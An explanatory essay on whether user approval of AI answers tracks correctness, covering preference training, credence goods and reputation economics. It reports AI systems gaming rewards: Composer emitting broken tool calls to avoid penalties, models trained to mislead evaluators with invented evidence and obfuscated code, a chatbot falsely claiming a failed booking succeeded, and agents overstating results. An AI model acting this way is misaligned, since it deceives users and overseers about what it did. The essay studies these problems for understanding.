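# When User Ratings of AI Answers Track Correctness

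## What it means for a rating to track correctness

A user rating is any signal of approval that a person gives an AI system while using it. Some ratings are deliberate, like clicking the thumbs-up icon under a chatbot's answer. Others are implied by what people do, like keeping the code an AI wrote or renewing a subscription. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) collect both kinds. They use them to train models to produce more of what people approve of and to help decide which version of a model to release.

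Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer yet, and may like a wrong one because it is fluent or agrees with what they already thought. Ratings track correctness when people approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones, and by a large enough margin that the more accurate model wins the comparison. The second condition is harder to meet than the first.

### The signals and what developers do with them

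Explicit feedback is a rating that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down, or a paired vote in which the user picks one of two answers to the same question. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as copying an answer, editing it, complaining or leaving. Developers use implicit feedback largely because explicit ratings are scarce.

Preference training uses these signals to change a model. Usually, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.) The reward model predicts approval, including approval that people give by mistake. If raters never notice a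 certain kind of error, their ratings won't train the chatbot to avoid it.

OpenAI used ratings both to train an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and to decide whether to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the model's final behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version, and found that they liked it, based on their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the user signals were positive.

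The GPT-4o update flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said that several changes, including a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode is about flattery, so it isn't direct evidence on factual errors. But it does show that the same bias can get through both training and release testing when both rely on the same kind of approval.

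Code editors can record what programmers do with a suggestion, which is a signal closer to the work than a rating. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its suggestion feature on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion (the share they accept is the acceptance rate). The method only works on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to get fresh data. For Composer, its coding model, Cursor also looks at what happens later in the user's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction into reward, with a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues call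 the objective noisy and say that seeing progress takes large batches of data.

Jackson and colleagues openly report reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those tasks carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the ratings come from real users than in a simulated test, because real users have work to finish. That seems right for failures that users notice, but an edit with a hidden fault stays in the codebase and counts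 as a success.

The link to correctness is even looser in open conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on building engaging chatbots, describes small models that predict whether a user will react to a reply in a particular way. The developers tried many signals and kept two to filter training data, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the chat. A user may continue because the reply was good, or because it was wrong and they are asking again.

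Developers can also use finer signals than this. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movement, in particular, greatly improves predictions of which of two answers a person prefers. Without such data or any worked examples, two language models predicted the preferred answer in 53% and 55% of the paper's 695 pairs, barely better than chance. But mouse data still helps predict only preference, which is useful for predicting correctness only if people tend to prefer correct answers.

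Renewals give no information about any single answer. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says adoption drives revenue, which pays for the next round of computing power and research. By staying or leaving, users choose between models and help determine which companies can afford to build the next ones.

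### The approval formula

Two numbers are enough to describe a group of raters for this purpose. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong answers that they disapprove of. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct answers that they disapprove of. If a model answers correctly with accuracy a, then its expected approval is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d) = (1 − d) + a(d − f).

The first term, 1 − d, is the same for every model that these raters judge, so it drops out of a comparison. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the approval gap is

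(d − f)(a₁ − a₂).

So the difference in approval between two models is d − f times the difference in their accuracy. If d equals f, approval carries no information about accuracy, however many ratings a company collects. If d is below f, which could happen where wrong answers are more pleasing than right ones, the more accurate model gets the lower approval rate.

Suppose one AI model is 95% accurate, another is 90% accurate, and two groups of raters judge both. The first group catches nine in ten errors and rarely objects to a correct answer. The second catches one in five errors and objects to one in ten correct answers. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that each group's rates are the same for both models.

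| Raters | Approval, 95% model | Approval, 90% model | Gap | Gap if the 90% model has 2 points more appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 90.75% | 86.5% | 4.25 points | 2.25 points |
| d = 0.2, f = 0.1 | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.5 points | −1.5 points |

The last column shows the result if the less accurate model has a warmer tone or nicer formatting that adds 2 points to its approval rate, whether or not its answers are right. The more accurate model still wins with the first group but loses with the second. Both groups approve of the more accurate model about 90% of the time, so a company can't tell which kind of rater it has from a high approval rate alone.

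The smaller gap is also harder to detect. The number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, and 4.25 is 8.5 times 0.5, so the second group has to supply about 72 times as many ratings (the exact ratio is nearer 69, because its ratings vary slightly less). Under the usual statistical conventions, the first group needs roughly 870 ratings per model and the second needs 60,000. A service with hundreds of millions of users can collect 60,000 ratings, but collecting more doesn't fix the appeal problem, because it only makes the service more confident in the wrong model.

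Paired votes follow the same formula if each voter judges the two answers separately, picks the one they approve of, and chooses at random if they approve of both or neither. The better model's winning margin is then (d − f) times the accuracy gap, so the first group of raters would split about 52.1 to 47.9 in its favour. Real voters may do better, because a contradiction between the answers suggests that one of them is wrong.

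Implicit signals add a complication, because a user who likes an answer but doesn't copy it looks the same in the data as one who dislikes it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as one that the user both liked and acted on by copying. If one satisfied user in ten copies, the 4.25-point gap becomes a gap of 0.425 points in copying rates. A model that lays out its answers so that they are easier to copy also gains on this measure without becoming more accurate.

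### Why the signal weakens as models improve

The approval gap between two models depends on their difference in accuracy, which must shrink as both approach 100%. With the good raters, for whom d − f is 0.85, cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% raises approval by 17 points. Cutting it from 10% to 5% raises approval by 4.25 points, and cutting it from 2% to 1% raises approval by 0.85 points. Each of these steps halves the errors, and the last is arguably the most valuable to someone who relies on the answers without checking.

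The advantage from appeal doesn't shrink in the same way. Against a rival that is 98% accurate, a perfectly accurate model gains only 1.7 points from these raters, so a rival with 2 points of extra appeal beats it. With the weaker raters, 2 points of extra appeal are enough for a model that is right only 80% of the time to tie with one that is always right.

A thumbs-down also becomes weaker evidence of an error as the model gets more accurate. At 90% accuracy, two thirds of the good raters' thumbs-downs go to wrong answers. At 99% accuracy, only about 15% do, because there are far fewer errors to catch and the raters still reject correct answers at the same rate. A developer who trains on thumbs-downs at 99% accuracy is mostly steering the model away from correct answers.

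The calculation above holds d and f fixed, but these may well change. The errors that remain could be the subtle ones, which would lower d. But people bring harder questions to better models, so accuracy on the questions they actually ask may stay well below 99%, and the signal would then fade more slowly than calculated.

### Search, experience and credence goods

The value of d depends largely on whether the person can find out that an answer is wrong. Economists have long sorted products in a similar way. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience qualities, which show only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, find all three in a restaurant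 meal. The diner can see the price on the menu and judge the taste after a bite, but doesn't know even after the meal whether the ingredients were organic. Economists also apply these labels to whole products. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as a search good and wine as an experience good. Car repair is a standard credence good.

AI tasks fall into the same three classes. A shortened email is a search good, because the user can judge it by reading it before sending it. A script that renames a folder of files is an experience good, because the user has to run it and check the folder. Advice on whether a contract clause would hold up in court is a credence good for most people. They may never find out whether it was correct, or may find out years after rating it.

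Many answers mix the three. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of programs that fail only in unusual cases and fluent answers with invented citations. A user can see that the program runs, much as a driver can see that the car starts again without knowing whether it needed the expensive repair. The rating then reflects the part the user can see. The paper uses this idea to model a market in which a more reliable AI costs more and runs slower, and only a fraction λ of users can recognise its reliability. If v is the value of fewer errors and ℓ is the annoyance of waiting, the average user perceives an advantage of λv − ℓ. Here λ plays roughly the same role as d − f does for ratings. For some values, both companies in the model sell the unreliable version even though people would be better off if one of them didn't. The model is theoretical and has no data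 behind it, but it shows how the weakness in thumbs ratings could also affect renewals.

Reviews of human services suggest that people comment even on what they can't judge. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews from the Washington, DC area. Reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more unsupported claims, and more comments on credence qualities (those that customers can't easily judge even after the service), than reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. In a separate experiment, readers reasonably found claims about credence qualities less credible. A system that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't discount such judgments unless its developers design it to.

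The class of a good also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem, and cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families. Similarly, a lawyer who asks about the contract clause has a much better d than a layperson.

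Whether a rating tracks correctness can also depend on whether the user later learns the right answer. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter) reports that 1,263 people who did an estimation task with an algorithm's help could not verify its quality. A later version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), describes the experiment in more detail. In December 2021, participants guessed how many dots were in an image, far too many to count in the 60 seconds they had, then saw the algorithm's estimate and guessed again, for 16 rounds. The algorithm gave everyone estimates that were much too low because it sampled only the sparse edges of each image. Explaining how it worked made people follow it less but did not improve their guesses. Showing them the true number after each round also made them follow it less, and their guesses improved. A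 dot-counting routine is very different from a chatbot, and the experiment measured guesses rather than ratings.

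## The case that users reward correct answers

In the dot-counting experiment, people guessed better once they could see the true number after each round. On the optimistic view of user ratings, most people who pay for AI get similar feedback, because they find out in their work whether the answer was right. For example, a programmer runs the function that the AI wrote, and a bookkeeper sees whether the accounts balance. People who catch a wrong answer rate it down, and people who keep catching wrong answers stop paying.

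Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Many of the tasks that people pay AI to do reveal a failure quickly, often because checking the result takes less work than producing it.
2. The heaviest users know their field, so most ratings come from people who can recognise a mistake.
3. An error that users notice costs the seller some of their trust.
4. Users can move to a rival at little cost.

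If all this is true, a developer that trains on user approval and depends on renewals has to make its models more accurate to do well. Because wrong answers fail quickly and users are knowledgeable, the detection rate d stays well above the false-alarm rate f in the approval formula. Disapproval then reduces the developer's income, because users lose trust and can easily switch.

The loss of income also gives the company a reason to look for errors that its raters miss. It can test its models on questions with known answers, or pay experts to grade them. So the optimist doesn't need thumbs ratings to be reliable, as long as errors eventually drive customers away.

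### Who makes the argument

Developers make the most direct case that users reward correct answers. OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users that "Our goals are aligned with yours", because if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more and will "subscribe for the long haul". The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. This argument assumes that users know whether the chatbot helped them, which is doubtful for credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use.

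Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, applies the argument to businesses, which supply most of her company's revenue. At a 2025 event covered in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she asked why a company that relies on a model that hallucinates less (states fewer falsehoods as fact) for its daily work would "go with a competitor that is going to score lower". In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), she said "It's actually really good for business to be safe". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* also links the company's success with big businesses to its focus on safety, though safety covers far more than correct answers.

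Amodei's argument depends on customers losing trust and being able to switch easily. At the WIRED event, she compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a car maker's crash tests. Car buyers learn about safety from tests that someone else ran, so the comparison supports the idea that customers reward measured reliability better than it supports the idea that they notice errors themselves. She qualified her argument in the Stanford interview, saying that models now improve so fast that taking the time to understand their risks can conflict with customers' desire to have the new model right away.

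The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had the best safety record of the four companies they compare, while Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of the difference. But some of the pressure to be safe came from regulators rather than passengers, and they say losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

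Narayanan and Kapoor also explain where the argument fails. After a crash, people can usually trace the harm to the vehicle, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from a social media feed is very hard to trace, and they say market forces there arguably failed to align profit with public benefit. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

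Some researchers assume in their models that users reward accuracy. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), which studies providers competing for users, assumes that people choose a provider that is accurate on their own cases. The paper defends this as a simplification of what happens over time as providers gain reputations and users learn from each other and see in hindsight who was right. It also assumes that users have the means to choose well and enough time to switch, and it acknowledges that competition could instead lead providers to exploit users' behavioural weaknesses.

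### Why repeat customers keep a seller honest

The economic argument behind this case is older than AI. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the hope of future sales is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality. They studied experience goods and assumed that no court would enforce the promises.

If the price just covers the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns nothing extra from future sales and so loses nothing when customers leave. A seller who secretly delivers a cheap version makes a one-time profit, so every seller cheats. Buyers expect this and won't pay for more than the minimum quality, so nobody makes the good product. In the model, this happens even though every buyer hears about every cheat by the next period.

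A higher price can keep sellers honest. If the good product sells for more than it costs to make, an honest seller earns a profit on each future sale, and a seller who cheats loses those profits. Sellers stay honest if the profits they would lose are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

The economist Carl Shapiro turned this condition into a simple formula in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and later published the analysis as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let p be the price, c the cost of the good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that the seller could pass off as good, and r the interest rate between one purchase and the next. Cheating once and closing down earns p − c₀. Staying honest forever earns p − c each period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays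 if

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

To keep a seller honest, the price has to exceed the cost by at least the interest on what the seller could save by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company spends $12 a month to serve a subscriber with an accurate model and could spend $4 with a careless one. At an interest rate of 1% a month, a profit of 8 cents a month per subscriber is enough if subscribers find out within a month. If they took two years to find out, the company would need about $2.16. If they had a one in five chance of noticing each month, it would need 40 cents.

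Those numbers support the optimistic view, since a fairly small profit will keep the seller honest even if buyers miss bad quality most of the time. But this holds only if buyers learn about quality after use, buy again, and are worth more to the seller than the gain from cheating them. Shapiro (1982) showed in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that even then reputation works imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

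AI services meet some of these conditions well. People use them often and renew monthly, and Klein and Leffler expect reputation to work better the more often people buy. They also argue that a firm's promises become more credible when it has spent money that it can't recover if customers leave, for example on advertising. Money spent on training a model arguably counts too.

Other features of AI fit the theory less well. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made the product, because otherwise a bad product hurts the reputation of the whole industry. Someone who uses an assistant inside another company's app may not know whose model wrote the answer. Klein and Leffler also expect the mechanism to fail where a dishonest producer can expand output very cheaply. Their extreme case is money, which costs almost nothing to print. Each AI answer has a computing cost, but a company can serve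 many more answers without hiring many more people.

Easy switching lets customers punish errors, but it also encourages rivals to undercut each other's prices, which removes the profit that a company would lose when a customer leaves. Keeping customers happy is also worth less if one subscriber in ten leaves every month for a newer model anyway. In the example above, that turnover raises the profit needed to keep the company honest from 8 cents to about 98 cents.

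### When buyers judge quality badly

Shapiro's formula allows for buyers who miss bad quality but not for buyers who mistake good quality for bad. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets in which people judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. He found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. This result is probably the optimist's best reply to the worry that users miss errors.

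To estimate roughly how strong the effect could be, suppose that services using the 95% and 90% accurate models from the approval example attract the same number of new users, who leave after the first answer they object to. If users never object to a correct answer, the more accurate service ends up with twice as many customers, whether users catch nine in ten errors or only one in five. If users sometimes object to correct answers, at the rates in the earlier example, its lead is about 46% with the good raters and only 5% with the weak ones. Real users also leave for reasons unrelated to errors, which would shrink all of these leads.

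In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) apply the repeat-purchase argument to AI. In their model, sellers buy answers from AI developers and resell them, and can pay to check each answer before delivery. A user who receives a hallucination leaves for good, so a seller checks when checking costs no more than the future profit it is expected to save. Sellers check more when more of their users care strongly about accuracy, so Iyidogan and Ozkes expect more checking and higher prices in fields like law and medicine.

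In the paper's numerical example, the cheaper AI model hallucinates 20% of the time, and a correct answer is worth 1 to a casual user and 3 to a demanding one. Checking levels off when about 5% of answers are still hallucinations, according to the paper's formula (the figure in its text, below 2%, doesn't match the values it gives). Sellers have to charge about 0.88 per answer to make that much checking worthwhile. Once demanding users make up more than about a quarter of the market, buying answers from a more accurate model is better.

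Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that users notice every hallucination and never mistake a correct answer for one. If we replace these perfect judges with the two groups of raters from the approval example, the number of customers that checking saves is multiplied by d − f. The price needed for the same amount of checking rises to about 1.10 with the good raters and 5.69 with the weak ones, which is more than a correct answer is worth to anyone in the model. If the weak raters never objected to correct answers, the price would be 1.56, so false alarms cause most of the increase. Legal and medical advice is often a credence good, so the assumption of perfect judges is least realistic where the model predicts the most checking.

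### The strong claim and the modest claim

The strong claim is that users rate the more accurate answer higher in most commercial use of AI. OpenAI's statement about shared goals comes close to this, since it covers everyone who might subscribe. The modest claim is that users do this in certain domains that can be identified in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between transport and social media fits the modest claim. So does the economic theory, since Klein and Leffler worked out the conditions under which reputation protects quality but didn't claim that most products meet them.

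If the strong claim is true, a developer can train on approval from all its users and expect accuracy to improve. If only the modest claim is true, the developer should rely on ratings in the domains where they track correctness and find another measure for the rest. The modest claim would matter more if models that learned to be accurate on checkable work also became more accurate on other work, but the economic argument doesn't imply that they would.

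The modest claim also becomes untestable if people call a domain suitable only after finding that its ratings track correctness. So optimists have to identify suitable domains by something other than ratings, such as how much effort checking takes, how soon a failure shows, or whether the rater suffers the consequences of a mistake.

### What each premise predicts

Quick failures and expertise can partly substitute for each other. A novice can see that a program crashes, and a lawyer can spot a bad clause before a court rules on it. The premises about trust and switching matter more for the claim that the market will reward the more accurate company than they do for training, since a developer can learn from a thumbs-down even if the user never leaves.

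| Premise | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks reveal failure quickly | Users reject wrong answers much more often than correct ones, especially on tasks that are quick to check | Users accept wrong answers without checking, even when a check is cheap |
| The heaviest users know their field | Experts catch more errors than novices without rejecting more correct answers, and supply a large share of ratings | Experts miss the same fluent errors, or most ratings concern subjects that the rater doesn't know |
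| A noticed error costs trust | People rely less on the product that made the error | Trust recovers before the next renewal, or people lose trust in AI generally and no particular seller suffers |
| Switching is cheap | Users and revenue move to a rival that becomes more accurate | Buyers stay put, or move mainly for price, speed or tone |

If users reward correct answers, they should prefer the more accurate of two versions of a model that differ only in accuracy. If the strong claim is true, they should also prefer it in most commercial uses when the other version has a friendlier tone or better formatting, as real rivals often will. The modest claim requires this only in the domains that optimists named beforehand.

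## The case that users reward answers that only look correct

Sceptics agree with the optimists that people punish the errors they notice, and that a company will fix errors that drive customers away. They worry about the errors that nobody notices, because answers containing them get the same approval as correct answers.

Some of these errors are in credence goods, such as legal advice, where users may never discover them. Others come to light only long after the rating. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The harm became apparent only after decades of large-scale use, so drivers' satisfaction did not reflect it.

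People also accept wrong answers that they could have checked, and a fluent explanation makes this more likely. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people, in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those were correct or not. If ratings behave like reliance, explanations lower both d and f, so approval goes up but d − f may not. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

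### Fixing errors and hiding them

Wentworth argues that training on approval makes the remaining problems harder to see, and compares it to paying software developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the money by fixing bugs or by making the program fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers' experience probably gets worse because nobody works on the hidden problems. Wentworth is mainly worried about catastrophic failures of future AI, but says the argument applies to weak systems too.

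Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Raters notice 80 of the errors and never object to a correct answer. Training on their ratings corrects those 80. The raters miss all 20 remaining errors, so the detection rate d has dropped from 80% to zero, even though the raters are as careful as before. Approval is now 100%, the same as a perfect model's, and more training on the same ratings can't remove any of the 20 errors. If the raters also object to 5% of correct answers, a perfect model gets 50 objections and this one gets 49.

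Optimists can reply that the model now makes 20 errors instead of 100. A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly argued that training on human feedback can still help, because it fixes some problems even though it hides others. Wentworth answered that companies would fix the noticeable problems anyway because customers see them, which is the optimists' own argument applied only to visible errors.

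The optimists are right about the total, but how much users gain depends on what they did with the 80 errors they noticed. If they threw those answers away, they acted on 920 answers before training, of which 20 (2.2%) were wrong. After training they act on all 1,000, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. The 80 extra correct answers are worth a lot, but each answer users act on is almost as likely to be wrong as before.

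The reply fails when training can also raise approval by making errors harder to see. Suppose training corrects 60 of the 80 noticed errors and disguises the other 20. Approval still reaches 100% and total errors still fall from 100 to 40, but users now miss 40 errors instead of 20. If training disguises a share s of the noticed errors, users miss 20 + 80s, so any disguising leaves them acting on more wrong answers than before training.

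Errors can become more common if training makes answers more pleasing at the expense of accuracy. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. However, they trained directly for warmth, not for users' approval.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes an early example in which a robot hand was supposed to grab a ball, but the human evaluator watched from only one angle and couldn't tell a real grasp from a hand that had moved between the ball and the camera. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Emmons describes a formal test for this kind of failure. Training must leave people overestimating the result and thinking better of it than they would if the system had behaved in the best way for them.

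### An experiment on misleading raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training has this effect on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

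Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and the other from people's judgments of arguments about passages like these. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

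| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the Chatbot Arena signal it fell by 1.8 points. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, the same evaluators detected wrong answers less often after training. With the Chatbot Arena signal, their detection rate d fell from 53% to 30%.

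After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

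Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A company choosing between the models by approval would have picked the misleading ones.

### The challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs caused much of this result. They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. A model trained this way can learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

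They then switched to a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human evaluators. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

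Wen's team replied in the same post that people with limited time can't check a long document either, so a reward model without the passage is realistic. This seems a fair point about user ratings, since someone who asks a chatbot about a contract often hasn't read it, while the chatbot has the whole text. Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both the model and the reward model, so their rerun doesn't show what training does when only the model has it. Nobody in this dispute has tested that case, which is the usual one with a credence good.

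The critics also accept that training on users' feedback, rather than paid annotators' judgments, gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a likely example. Carroll had earlier studied the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

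In a setting that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It recognised those users and behaved well with the rest, so a developer looking at average ratings would probably see nothing wrong. The users were simulated by language models, so the experiment shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users create that incentive.

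### Whether the raters are to blame

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested three collections of human votes and found that agreement with the user had only a modest effect on which answer people chose. A preference for agreement is a popular explanation for flattering chatbots. Most often the two answers being compared were equally agreeable. In one collection, annotators from five countries often voted against the more validating answer.

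The reward model can add its own bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges for bias toward length, structure, jargon and vagueness, and found that their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. These features predicted the models' preferences much better than people's. Sceptics who blame users for all of the bias are probably overstating their case, and developers could remove some of it without finding better raters.

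In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at looking useful than at being useful, especially on work that is hard to check. When AI agents worked alone on very difficult tasks, some cheated and overstated their results. These runs got less done but looked better to AI reviewers. Greenblatt was mostly using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, and says this way of using them was unusual.

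Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, because he expects quick progress on the failures that are easier to notice and measure. He thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result. He also found that a model that had skipped part of a task would typically admit it when asked directly, so at least some hidden failures are easy to uncover.

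### Ratings given after the outcome

A middle position between the two views is that ratings track correctness only where people can see how things turned out. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that developers can find and fix faults when a person can judge an AI's behaviour directly, but not when the problems become too subtle to catch.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide the best evidence for the middle position. They trained two shopping chatbots on a simulated customer's ratings. The customer rated one chatbot right after the conversation and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after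 buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Result with human shoppers | Chatbot trained on ratings before the outcome | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the misleading one slightly ahead. Once they knew what they had bought, they rated the other chatbot more than a point higher. These were real people, and the only thing they lacked when they gave the early ratings was knowledge of the outcome.

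Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots on other kinds of questions. On a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44. It scored 0.43 after training on early ratings and 0.50 after training on later ratings. This is some evidence that models trained to be accurate on tasks where outcomes are visible also become more accurate on other tasks, though the experiment used a small model and a simulated customer.

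On the middle position, optimists are right that ordinary people can be good raters. The shoppers didn't need to know anything about televisions, only whether the one they had bought was 8K. Renewals also look better than thumbs ratings on this view, because a subscriber has had a month to find out which answers failed. But sceptics are right that high approval is weak evidence of accuracy when people never learn the outcome. Even on a checkable task, a user may give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat before finding out whether the answer was correct.

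Wen's programming task is a difficult case for this position, assuming the result holds up against the criticism of its code. The evaluators could run the programs, but after the model was trained they still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. They saw only the results of their own few tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing tests like those. For ratings to track correctness, people have to see the result they care about, which for a program may be what it does months later with an input that nobody thought to test.

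## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

The optimists' first premise depends on how much work it takes to check an AI's answer. A task is checkable if an ordinary user could verify the result with much less effort than doing the task. Researchers disagree about how common checkable tasks are. Most of them want to know whether people can supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are. The disagreement also matters for ratings, because a user who finds an answer too much work to check can only rate how it looks.

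### The claim that checking is cheaper

Mathematics has the clearest examples. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful on a problem like this, because users can reject wrong answers almost instantly.

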